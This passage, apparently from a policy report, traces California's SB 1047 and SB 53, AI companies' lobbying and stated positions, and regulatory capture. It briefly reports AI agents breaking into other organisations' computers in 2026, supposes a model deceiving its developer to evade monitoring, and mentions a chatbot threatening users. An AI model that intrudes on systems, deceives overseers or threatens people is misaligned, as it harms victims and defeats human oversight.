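| Drop a rule on uniform prices for computing power and models | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Make the quality of a company's framework relevant to whether it took reasonable care | Adopted |
| Limit penalties where no harm has occurred | Partly adopted; the Attorney General could still seek court orders |
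| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Rejected |
| Drop checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power | Rejected |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Mostly rejected |

Wiener, the bill's author, confirmed that some of these changes came from Anthropic. He said the amendments did not include everything the company had requested but that "we accepted a number of very reasonable amendments", according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. But Calvin attributes the change on prices to start-ups and larger companies, and says several groups had worried about the cost of a new agency.

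Other changes made the bill stricter. In its 2024 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed outside audits starting in 2028, but the final bill required them starting in 2026. The August amendments made the state's rules for auditors binding and required companies to publish their frameworks and audit reports, with some redactions.

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was "halfway" between Anthropic's own version and the original. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs but was not certain, and it did not ask him to sign. Anthropic had won many of the changes by offering its support, but it did not give Wiener a clear endorsement in return.

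The same day, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models because they matter for national security and competition with China. It left narrower subjects, such as bias in hiring and deepfakes, to the states. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly true, since OpenAI objected to who would enforce the rules and hardly discussed what they required.

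Meta took a third approach. Its lobbyist Kevin McKinley said that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix" (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and allied trade associations wrote in their request for a veto that there was "no fixing this bill". An opponent that expects to stop a bill gains little by suggesting improvements, because they make it easier to pass.

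Democrats in Congress also objected to the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter on 7 August setting out Representative Zoe Lofgren's objections, and OpenAI quoted it two weeks later. In a second letter after the amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still found "substantial problems". Their opposition made it politically safer for a Democratic governor to reject the bill, in a way that companies' letters could not.

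### The governor's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for vetoing the bill on 29 September. He thought a threshold based on cost and computing power could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

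Newsom's veto was the outcome OpenAI wanted, but he explicitly rejected the company's main argument. In his veto message, he disagreed with people who said California had no role in national security risks from AI, and wrote that a state law might well be justified if Congress did not act. The message therefore doesn't show that OpenAI persuaded him, although he may have had political reasons that he left out.

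Governor Gavin Newsom enlisted experts to advise the state on the day he vetoed SB 1047, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley led the resulting working group. Li had criticised SB 1047, so the bill's supporters had reason to worry about the result. But after taking comments on its draft, the group recommended much of what the supporters wanted on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers.

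### SB 53 and the price of agreement

Wiener based SB 53 partly on the experts' report. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored the bill that Newsom vetoed, sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project. The table compares the new law with the vetoed bill. Its last column lists who had earlier asked for a similar change or objected to the old provision.

| Subject | SB 1047, passed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Who had asked |
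|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | No named group; trade associations opposed the revenue test |
| Safety framework | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Large developers choose the contents, publish them and follow them | Anthropic |
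| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | Anthropic, which wanted less enforcement before harm |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No such duty | California Chamber of Commerce |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | No such duty | Unnamed opponents of SB 53 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anthropic |
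| Cloud computing | Providers check large customers | No such duty | Anthropic; California Chamber of Commerce |
| Whistleblowers | Includes contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Anthropic, on contractors |
| State oversight | New board approves updated thresholds | Technology department advises legislators | Anthropic, in part |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of a model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | Trade associations |

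SB 53 includes most of the published framework and honesty rules from Anthropic's 2024 alternative, but not its liability after a catastrophe. Anthropic had warned in its second letter that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. It still endorsed SB 53, which adds fines for companies that break their frameworks but lets each company decide how demanding its framework is.

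The legislature made many of the cuts in amendments dated 5 September 2025, six days before a committee hearing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes them as responses to opponents' concerns. Besides removing audits, the changes since the committee's earlier vote cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Companies would also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of risks from models they use internally, instead of having to publish the assessments.

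The number of supporters made little difference to these cuts. The committee listed more than 50 organisations in favour of the bill, including unions, children's charities and AI safety groups, and nine against. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies thanked Wiener for the changes but still wouldn't support the bill, and they called the reduced $1 million fine excessive.

SB 53 follows only some of the experts' advice. It combines compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public, as they recommended, but the state doesn't have to review the public's reports. It also protects some employees who report a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law. But it doesn't require outside evaluation, and it uses a revenue threshold despite the experts' warning that small companies can build risky models.

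Newsom signed SB 53 although it kept the computing threshold he had criticised in SB 1047 and added a test of company size, so the threshold can't fully explain his veto of SB 1047. SB 53's lighter duties and his own experts' report probably made it much easier to accept. He presented the law as a way to protect the public while the industry continued to grow (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). He also called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

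### How voluntary practices changed on the way into law

Safety frameworks went from company policy in 2023 to an international commitment at Seoul in May 2024, and then to a legal duty in California. Anthropic helped connect these steps in July 2024, when it told legislators that the frameworks in the SB 1047 bill resembled those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and cited the Seoul commitment.

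The legal duty adds requirements that the promise lacked. A large developer in California must cover cyber security, internal use of its models and its response to incidents in its framework. It must review the framework every year, and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules or making materially false statements about them. The developer can still lower its standards, but if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic decided to drop its pause pledge in February 2026, and it did not prevent the change.

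Incident reporting became narrower on its way into law. The UK's 2023 guidance suggested that companies report near misses as well as incidents. SB 1047 covered the theft of model weights and critical failures of safety controls if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred. SB 53 covers the theft of weights and loss of control of a model only if either results in death or injury.

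This leaves a gap in SB 53's reporting rules that became more obvious in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. An intrusion that injures nobody does not meet the law's test for loss of control. A developer might still have to report it if the model deceived its developer to evade monitoring and materially increased catastrophic risk, or if the damage reached $1 billion. Otherwise, the state may learn of the intrusion only if the company or the victim chooses to disclose it.

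### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. The original text was tougher than SB 53, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and allowing penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought much of it closer to California's law. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million, but the 72-hour deadline stayed. A company that operates in both states therefore has to meet the 72-hour deadline, although California still has the longer one that Anthropic requested. New York also created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

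Hochul had bargaining power because a governor can refuse to sign a bill unless legislators promise to amend it. Outsiders find these negotiations harder to follow than a committee vote because the parties settle the changes privately and the legislature passes them later.

Illinois's SB 315 of 2026 includes an audit requirement, the safeguard that California removed to reduce opposition. A provision that one legislature drops can therefore return in another, and companies that want a single set of rules may have to oppose the same provision several times.

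### Money in lobbying and elections

Federal disclosures show that AI companies quickly expanded their lobbying during the fight over SB 1047. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, but its total isn't directly comparable because it also lobbies on social media, privacy and competition. These figures exclude lobbying in Sacramento, which California records separately.

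Election spending soon involved much larger sums. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and who was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

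People from leading developers were therefore funding opposing sides. The amounts do not show what either side achieved, since a candidate may win for many other reasons. But spending against a legislator who wrote a law may lead other legislators to decide that a similar bill isn't worth the risk. Comparing drafts would not reveal this effect.

### What five companies wanted in 2026

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the main policy statements of five developers in November. One subject was pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws.

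| Company | Control over releases | Outside audits | State and federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test models and block dangerous ones | Assessors assigned at random | No pre-emption unless federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal |
| OpenAI | The existing federal institute becomes the main testing body; its power to stop a release is left open | Every state law should require them | State laws lead towards a national standard |
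| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | Yearly, at first checking whether a company followed its own process | Defers to federal authority on national security; no explicit position on pre-emption |
| Microsoft | A regulator licenses models and data centres | Outside testing as part of licensing | Its president, Brad Smith, has criticised the current patchwork |
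| Meta | No review before release; companies share partly trained models and staff with the government | Not mentioned | No position on pre-emption listed |

Microsoft's entry is the least reliable for 2026 because it relies mainly on a 2023 policy paper. The comparison covers public statements, which may differ from what company lobbyists say in private.

In 2024, OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models and opposed California's bill. By 2026, it wanted every state law to require a public safety framework, incident reports and independent audits, and wanted federal officials to handle national security and highly technical reviews. It may have changed its mind about the risks, or it may have concluded that Congress would not act soon and that similar state laws were better than conflicting ones.

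Anthropic had gone further. In 2024 it opposed a new state agency and most enforcement before harm occurred, but two years later it wanted an agency that could stop a model's release. These positions are more consistent than they look, because Anthropic had written in August 2024 that more prescriptive rules might make sense "in as little as 2-3 years", once companies understood the best practices. It had also said from the start that national security risks might be best handled by the federal government.

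Meta's position changed the least. In 2024 it objected to a mandate based on standards that did not yet exist, and in 2026 it rejected any review before release, arguing that the United States could lose its lead if releases were delayed by even a month. Meta did not mention audits, which is odd because a few weeks earlier Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly drafted the White House accord that promised them.

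These differences are too large for industry to have a single position on frontier AI law. Only Anthropic and Microsoft proposed letting a public body refuse a model, and Meta rejected the idea. Legislators can use such splits. Wiener, for example, could answer the claim that SB 53 was unworkable by pointing to a leading developer that supported it.

Still, the firms' agreements sometimes reveal more than their disputes. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI both saw federal action as the natural response to national security risks, though they disagreed about whether California should wait for it. Anthropic and the trade associations also objected to broad whistleblower protections, but by 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI supported industry-wide protections. An official who hears from only one company could easily mistake its commercial interest for technical advice, and even a request made by all of them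 could reflect a shared interest rather than good advice.

### Objections from outside the leading companies

Pielemeier and colleagues note that advocates, governments and competitors such as Cohere pushed back against the companies' calls for regulation. Cohere has an obvious interest in who writes the rules, because the largest developers may be able to afford duties designed around them more easily than Cohere can. Its objection would still matter if rules written for a few companies became the standard for everyone.

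Pielemeier and colleagues found many proposals but few clear rules, and argue for human-rights-based governance that makes plain who is responsible and liable when something goes wrong. Independent audits alone would not achieve this, because an audit can show that a company followed its process without giving an injured person any remedy.

Social Europe (2026) argued from a labour perspective that the developers' agenda is too narrow, because a system can stay fully under its operator's control and still help an army choose the wrong target or let an employer cut jobs and keep the gains. Some people had similarly criticised SB 1047 for neglecting discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. California's unions backed SB 53 even though it did not address most of those subjects.

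### How governments answered

The US government resisted binding rules in 2026, even as the heads of leading developers asked for stronger safeguards. President Trump said that new guardrails would benefit China, according to Social Europe, and the White House settled for a voluntary accord. In December 2025, Trump had also signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, and the Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

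This leaves companies that want national rules in an awkward position. Anthropic and OpenAI still treat state laws as useful while there is no federal law, and the administration's opposition gives states a reason to act first.

In 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom told officials to draft new safety measures, and Social Europe reported that these might include a "kill switch" for frontier models. SB 1047 had already required developers to be able to shut their models down, and the California Chamber of Commerce had cited that requirement when it asked Newsom to veto the bill. The incidents of 2026 may have done more to revive the idea than its supporters' lobbying, though those supporters had kept a detailed version available.

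Britain's plans were less settled. At the Labour Party conference that autumn, Andy Burnham promised to put AI "centre stage" during Britain's G20 presidency and develop a global code. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was reluctant to legislate at home and would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

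John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can train a model in Britain on its own or licensed material, and a developer that copies other people's work is more likely to be sued by the owners than charged with a crime. Narayan's argument also doesn't cover models that companies train abroad and offer to British users, which are the main concern of the MPs who called for a bill in November.

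The British public favours more oversight than the government had offered. In a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries, reported by Social Europe, more than four in five British respondents wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Researchers ran the survey in 2024 and 2025, so the answers were not a reaction to the later incidents. The answers concern generative AI in general and don't show whether the public would prefer Anthropic's agency, Google's industry-funded body or the regulator that MPs proposed.

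## Regulatory capture: how to recognise it and how to guard against it

To show regulatory capture, a critic needs evidence that the public lost out and that companies caused the loss. It isn't enough that companies got something they wanted, because they do from most laws, and the public sometimes benefits too. Critics often use the term for changes like the one to California's SB 53, where legislators reduced the fines after opponents objected, but such a change isn't evidence of capture by itself.

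### What capture means

The economist George Stigler made the idea of regulatory capture famous in 1971, when he argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Occupational licensing was one of his examples, because a licence keeps newcomers out and lets existing businesses charge more. A rule can be worth a lot of money to a few companies while costing each voter too little to fight over. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects large technology companies to influence AI rules in much the same way.

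Stigler thought researchers should work out a law's real purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that nearly every rule benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will almost always find them. They also question the use of an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new federal railroad commission, because the commission would gradually adopt the industry's view. The letter is evidence only of what one interested lawyer predicted, though scholars have often quoted it as proof that companies captured the commission.

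Carpenter and Moss reserve the term "regulatory capture" for cases in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Capture can produce too little regulation or too much. They call it "corrosive capture" when companies obtain weaker rules or weaker enforcement. Their examples of moves that have raised suspicion of corrosive capture include rulings by two federal banking agencies that kept states from applying their mortgage laws to federally chartered lenders. A federal override of state AI laws would raise the same suspicion if companies had lobbied for it and no comparable federal protection replaced those laws.

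Capture also comes in degrees. It is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system, and weak when special interests have made the rules worse but the public still gains from them. Unions and AI safety groups backed SB 53, so they presumably thought it better than no law. If they were right, any capture by companies was weak, and the remedy would be to strengthen the law rather than repeal it.

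*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes how companies can send policymakers more information than officials can assess, so that decisions get less scrutiny. It draws on the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's 2010 article on "information capture" in the Duke Law Journal, but uses the term more broadly, to include withholding information and influencing which problems officials consider.

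Doole, Stephens and Bertram, writing about environmental regulation, define capture more loosely, as the attempt by vested interests to gain excessive influence over any part of a regulatory system. This definition is helpful to a government deciding where to put safeguards, because the government need not wait for proof of damage. It is less helpful for judging whether a particular policy has been captured, since people who lose an argument tend to think the winner had too much influence.

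### Carpenter's test

Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest required, precisely enough that somebody could show the claim to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a significant part of it.

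Motive alone is not enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss compare it to a murder case in which the victim's son had argued with him days earlier. The police would have reason to investigate the son, but a court could not convict him on the argument alone. They acknowledge that a test this strict may miss some real cases. Even their best American candidate for capture, the agency that once controlled which airlines could fly which routes, does not meet the test because there is too little proof of the industry's part.

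The public interest is hard to define. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that researchers could define it using laws that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works better for an old field such as drug safety than for frontier AI, which still has few laws to compare a policy with.

### Was the 2023 summit's scope captured?

Carpenter and Moss's test is meant for regulation, and the Bletchley summit did not regulate anyone. The test also requires a repeated pattern, whereas the summit's scope was a single decision. The test's three steps are still useful for examining the complaint that industry narrowed the agenda.

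| Step | What the record shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What the public interest required | The government's own definition of AI safety included psychological and economic harm to individuals | A reason why this summit, and not another forum, had to cover those harms |
| A shift towards industry's interest | The two risks chosen for the summit were much narrower than that definition | Evidence that the narrower scope benefited companies at the public's expense |
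| Industry's intent and effect | Developers had early access to the organisers, and their researchers had co-written an influential paper on frontier AI | A company's request to leave out other harms, or an earlier and broader plan that officials changed |

The narrowing can be shown clearly, but whether it departed from the public interest is open to reasonable disagreement. People who think the public most needed protection from workplace surveillance will see a departure, while those who think no other forum was dealing with catastrophic risks may see a government filling a gap. The government's definition of safety doesn't settle which harms should have come first.

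It is also unclear whether frontier developers gained from the summit's narrow scope. The summit directed attention to their future models and led to an agreement on testing them. A company that sold software for screening job applicants had a clearer reason to welcome the scope. Some large companies sold both kinds of product, so they could have gained in one business while facing more scrutiny in the other.

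The evidence is weakest on whether developers caused the government to choose these objectives. The government published them in the same week that formal talks with frontier AI organisations began, so those talks are unlikely to explain the choice. Developers could have influenced officials earlier and informally, but pressure from safety non-profits and the need for American and Chinese agreement could also explain it. Capture is therefore unproven. Minutes of meetings from summer 2023, or dated drafts of the objectives, could strengthen or weaken the case for it.

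### What seventeen experts said

Because much of the relevant contact is private, Wei and colleagues interviewed people who knew the policy process. They held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, an advocacy group and a foundation. Four interviews were with European experts, one of them British. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

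They showed interviewees a list of ways in which industry can influence policy, invited additions, and asked which ones mattered most for AI.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influencing which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing research through funding, jobs and computing power |
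| Information management | 9 | Withholding information or releasing it selectively |
| Status | 7 | Benefiting from the prestige of technical experts and executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing coverage, for instance through sponsored content |

Interviewees described two tactics that show how some of these channels work. Neither requires a company to say anything false. A former congressional staffer said companies preferred to argue over technical details because they knew far more about them than legislators did. A British expert said that framing a political question as a technical one can shut out groups with a stake in it.

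Only one expert discussed information overload, the tactic associated with Wagner. In frontier AI, officials may be hampered more by what companies withhold than by how much they send. This is consistent with Tran and colleagues' finding that businesses cited less evidence than most other commenters.

Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about industry's influence. They were mainly concerned about weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed the fear that large companies would use regulation against competitors, and one of them thought this fear made little sense when a training run could cost a billion dollars. The interviewees named 14 goals for regulation, so they would probably have disagreed at the first step of Carpenter's test.

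Interviews can reveal channels that leave no public record. But the figure of 15 out of 17 shows only that most of these experts considered agenda-setting important, not how often companies succeeded at it. The list may have prompted interviewees to mention channels they would not otherwise have raised, and many of them worked for organisations that compete with companies for officials' attention. Wei and colleagues did not choose the interviewees at random, and interviewed them before the fights over SB 1047 and SB 53.

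### What 100 news articles showed

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in press coverage. They developed a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations;
- conflicting roles, such as officials who own shares in companies they regulate;
- market influence, such as using a dominant position to set standards;
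- avoiding the law, by ignoring it, misreading it or moving work elsewhere;
- influence over knowledge and public debate, such as funding research or playing down risks.

They then applied the list to 100 articles, of which 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared with one another. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. Two people read each article separately, then agreed on a final set of labels. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and 11 articles contained none.

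About half of the articles also contained an argument that could justify giving companies what they wanted. The most common, in 16 of the 100, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, so their 249 instances are not 249 captured policies. Some would not count as steps towards capture under the stricter definition. For example, ignoring existing law was among the most common mechanisms, but a company that breaks copyright law has not turned that law to its own advantage. The company would come closer to doing so if it persuaded officials to stop enforcing the law.

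The choice of articles also strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles researchers had shared but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. The researchers had shared articles they considered relevant, while the Reuters reports were selected for headlines containing words such as "Google", "antitrust" or "rule". The two readers' judgements varied too. Before discussing their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for just 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

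Press coverage records public events well, such as a minister's move to a technology company, as well as the arguments that companies and politicians use, but it is a poor guide to private influence. Interviewees identified advocacy as important in 13 of the 17 interviews, yet lobbying hardly appeared in the Reuters sample, probably because reporters seldom see it. Neither study compared what companies asked for with what governments then did, which Carpenter's test requires. The successive drafts of the European code are better evidence for that comparison, though they cover only one policy.

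### Does safety language protect the leading companies?

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use "AI safety" to resist regulatory oversight. One common suspicion is that large developers exaggerate dangers to win rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Another is that they offer their own safety practices as a substitute for law.

The interviews give little support to the first. Wei and colleagues also warn that some companies' accusations of capture seem self-serving. A firm that would have to obey a new rule can gain by calling it a favour to its competitors.

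There is more evidence for the second suspicion. Experts told Wei and colleagues that company scaling policies and the 2023 White House commitments had helped set the agenda for regulation. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on lost skills and addiction as neglected AI risks, argues that current safety priorities rest on corporate initiatives and technical research. If officials start with the companies' list of dangers, they may never consider those that companies have no reason to study.

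A safety practice can be worthwhile even if a company invented it, and Wei and colleagues note that self-regulation is often beneficial. If the company would accept a legal duty to follow the practice, with outsiders checking, it is less likely to be using the practice to avoid regulation, although it may still want a version that suits it.

### Can calls for evidence become a way to delay?

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani and 16 co-authors, 2024) argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that governments should meet a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" measures. Governor Newsom appealed to the same principle when he vetoed SB 1047 that autumn.

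Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent governments from getting the information they need. Companies hold much of it and may not publish it unless the law requires them to. After its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for instance, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some disasters also give little warning. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded.

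Industries facing rules on tobacco, acid rain and climate change sought to delay them by promoting doubt and calling for more research. Casper and colleagues compare a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047 with tobacco testimony from 1965 to show how similar the arguments sound. But people who sincerely want better evidence use similar words, so the resemblance is weak evidence of anyone's motives.

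Their complaint about conflicts of interest is more specific. The 2024 article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had company ties. The five included a vice-president at Meta and several founders of AI firms. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. A legislator deciding how much weight to give the article's argument would want to know about these ties, though they don't make the argument wrong.

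The two groups agree more than their dispute suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for incident reporting and model evaluation, and asked policymakers to investigate transparency requirements. Casper and colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals, meant mainly to help governments identify and study risks. Bommasani later helped write the California report that led to SB 53, which requires some of this disclosure. The groups still disagree about costly or restrictive rules, such as a ban on releasing a model, when the danger is plausible but nobody has seen it happen.

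People who ask for more evidence can show good faith by saying what evidence would change their minds and supporting rules to collect it. Someone who wants proof that a model is dangerous, but opposes both outside testing and incident reports, is asking for proof that officials are unlikely to get.

### Would a strong regulator be captured too?

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues against a central government regulator because a single agency may adapt too slowly and companies would have only one body to win over. Under Ball's plan, the government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models.

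Competition between certifiers could encourage better methods, but it could also reward the most lenient certifier. Carpenter and Moss describe banks that arranged their business to come under the least rigorous regulator. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this race to the bottom, and the government would oversee the certifiers. The overseer would also become a target for capture. Experts told Wei and colleagues that private auditors can be captured too, because they may depend on developers for work and attend the same events.

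Dickinson would avoid capture by relying mostly on general laws about fraud, contracts and harm. Those laws are harder for one industry to rewrite, but courts usually apply them after somebody has been hurt, so they offer less protection when the harm could be very large or irreversible. The possibility of capture is therefore a reason to design a regulator carefully and let others check its work, but not a sufficient reason to have none.

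### Remedies and their costs

No single measure would deal with every form of influence, and each has costs.

| Remedy | What it would improve | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| In-house expertise | Officials could check technical claims themselves | Salaries; recruits may share the industry's assumptions |
| Published meeting records | Outsiders could see who asked for what, and when | Staff time; conversations may move elsewhere |
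| Conflict-of-interest rules | Officials and advisers would have less to gain from helping a company | Fewer experts may be willing to serve |
| Funding for civil-society participation | Small groups could follow long, technical processes | Public money; ministers may favour friendly groups |
| Reasoned replies to submissions | Outsiders could see why officials rejected an argument | Slower decisions |
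| Citizens' panels | People outside organised groups could influence priorities | Months of work; organisers choose who briefs the panel |

**In-house expertise** is the most expensive remedy but probably the most important, because without it officials must rely on the companies they are supposed to check. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit experts if it spends enough. But companies want the same people, and one expert in Wei and colleagues' study predicted that industry would compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. A team of only engineers could also miss discrimination or workplace harm, so governments need lawyers and social scientists as well.

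Publishing **meeting records** is much cheaper. The European Commission's register let campaigners calculate that 77% of senior officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. But the number of meetings doesn't show what companies requested. A register would be more useful if it included a short summary of each meeting and any documents the visitors provided, with security details removed. Most of the experts doubted that transparency alone would do much to curb industry influence. Better records would still help researchers with the third step of Carpenter's test, where evidence is usually hardest to find.

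**Conflict-of-interest rules** should begin with disclosure, which takes very little effort and would have addressed much of the criticism of the 2024 article. Stricter rules may be necessary for people with power over policy. Birhane and colleagues found ten reported cases of people moving between government and industry, and in four of them officials still had a stake in a company. A ban on such holdings is easier to justify than a long ban on later employment, which could deter people governments badly need. Ethics offices also need to understand the industry, since one expert said their reviews were less rigorous for AI than for older fields.

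**Funding for civil-society participation** would have helped small groups follow the drafting of the European code. An independent body could award the money, so that ministers could not reward groups for agreeing with them. But funding achieves little if groups join the process late. An expert on EU policy told Wei and colleagues that the period before a first draft may matter most, because that is when officials decide what the law will look like.

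**Reasoned replies** would improve on consultations such as the NTIA's, and the European code's drafters showed that it is possible to explain major changes within months. But a duty to answer everything could backfire. Dickinson notes that American agencies facing heavy procedural demands often turn to informal guidance, which gets less public scrutiny. Governments could limit the duty to the main arguments and to specific proposals for changing the text.

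**Citizens' panels** could help with the first step of Carpenter's test by giving officials a considered public view of which harms matter most. A panel is small, and its conclusions may depend on which experts speak to it, so the organisers should invite experts who disagree with each other and publish what they tell the panel. To influence an agenda like Bletchley's, a panel would also need to report before ministers publish their objectives, which the People's Panel on AI could not do.
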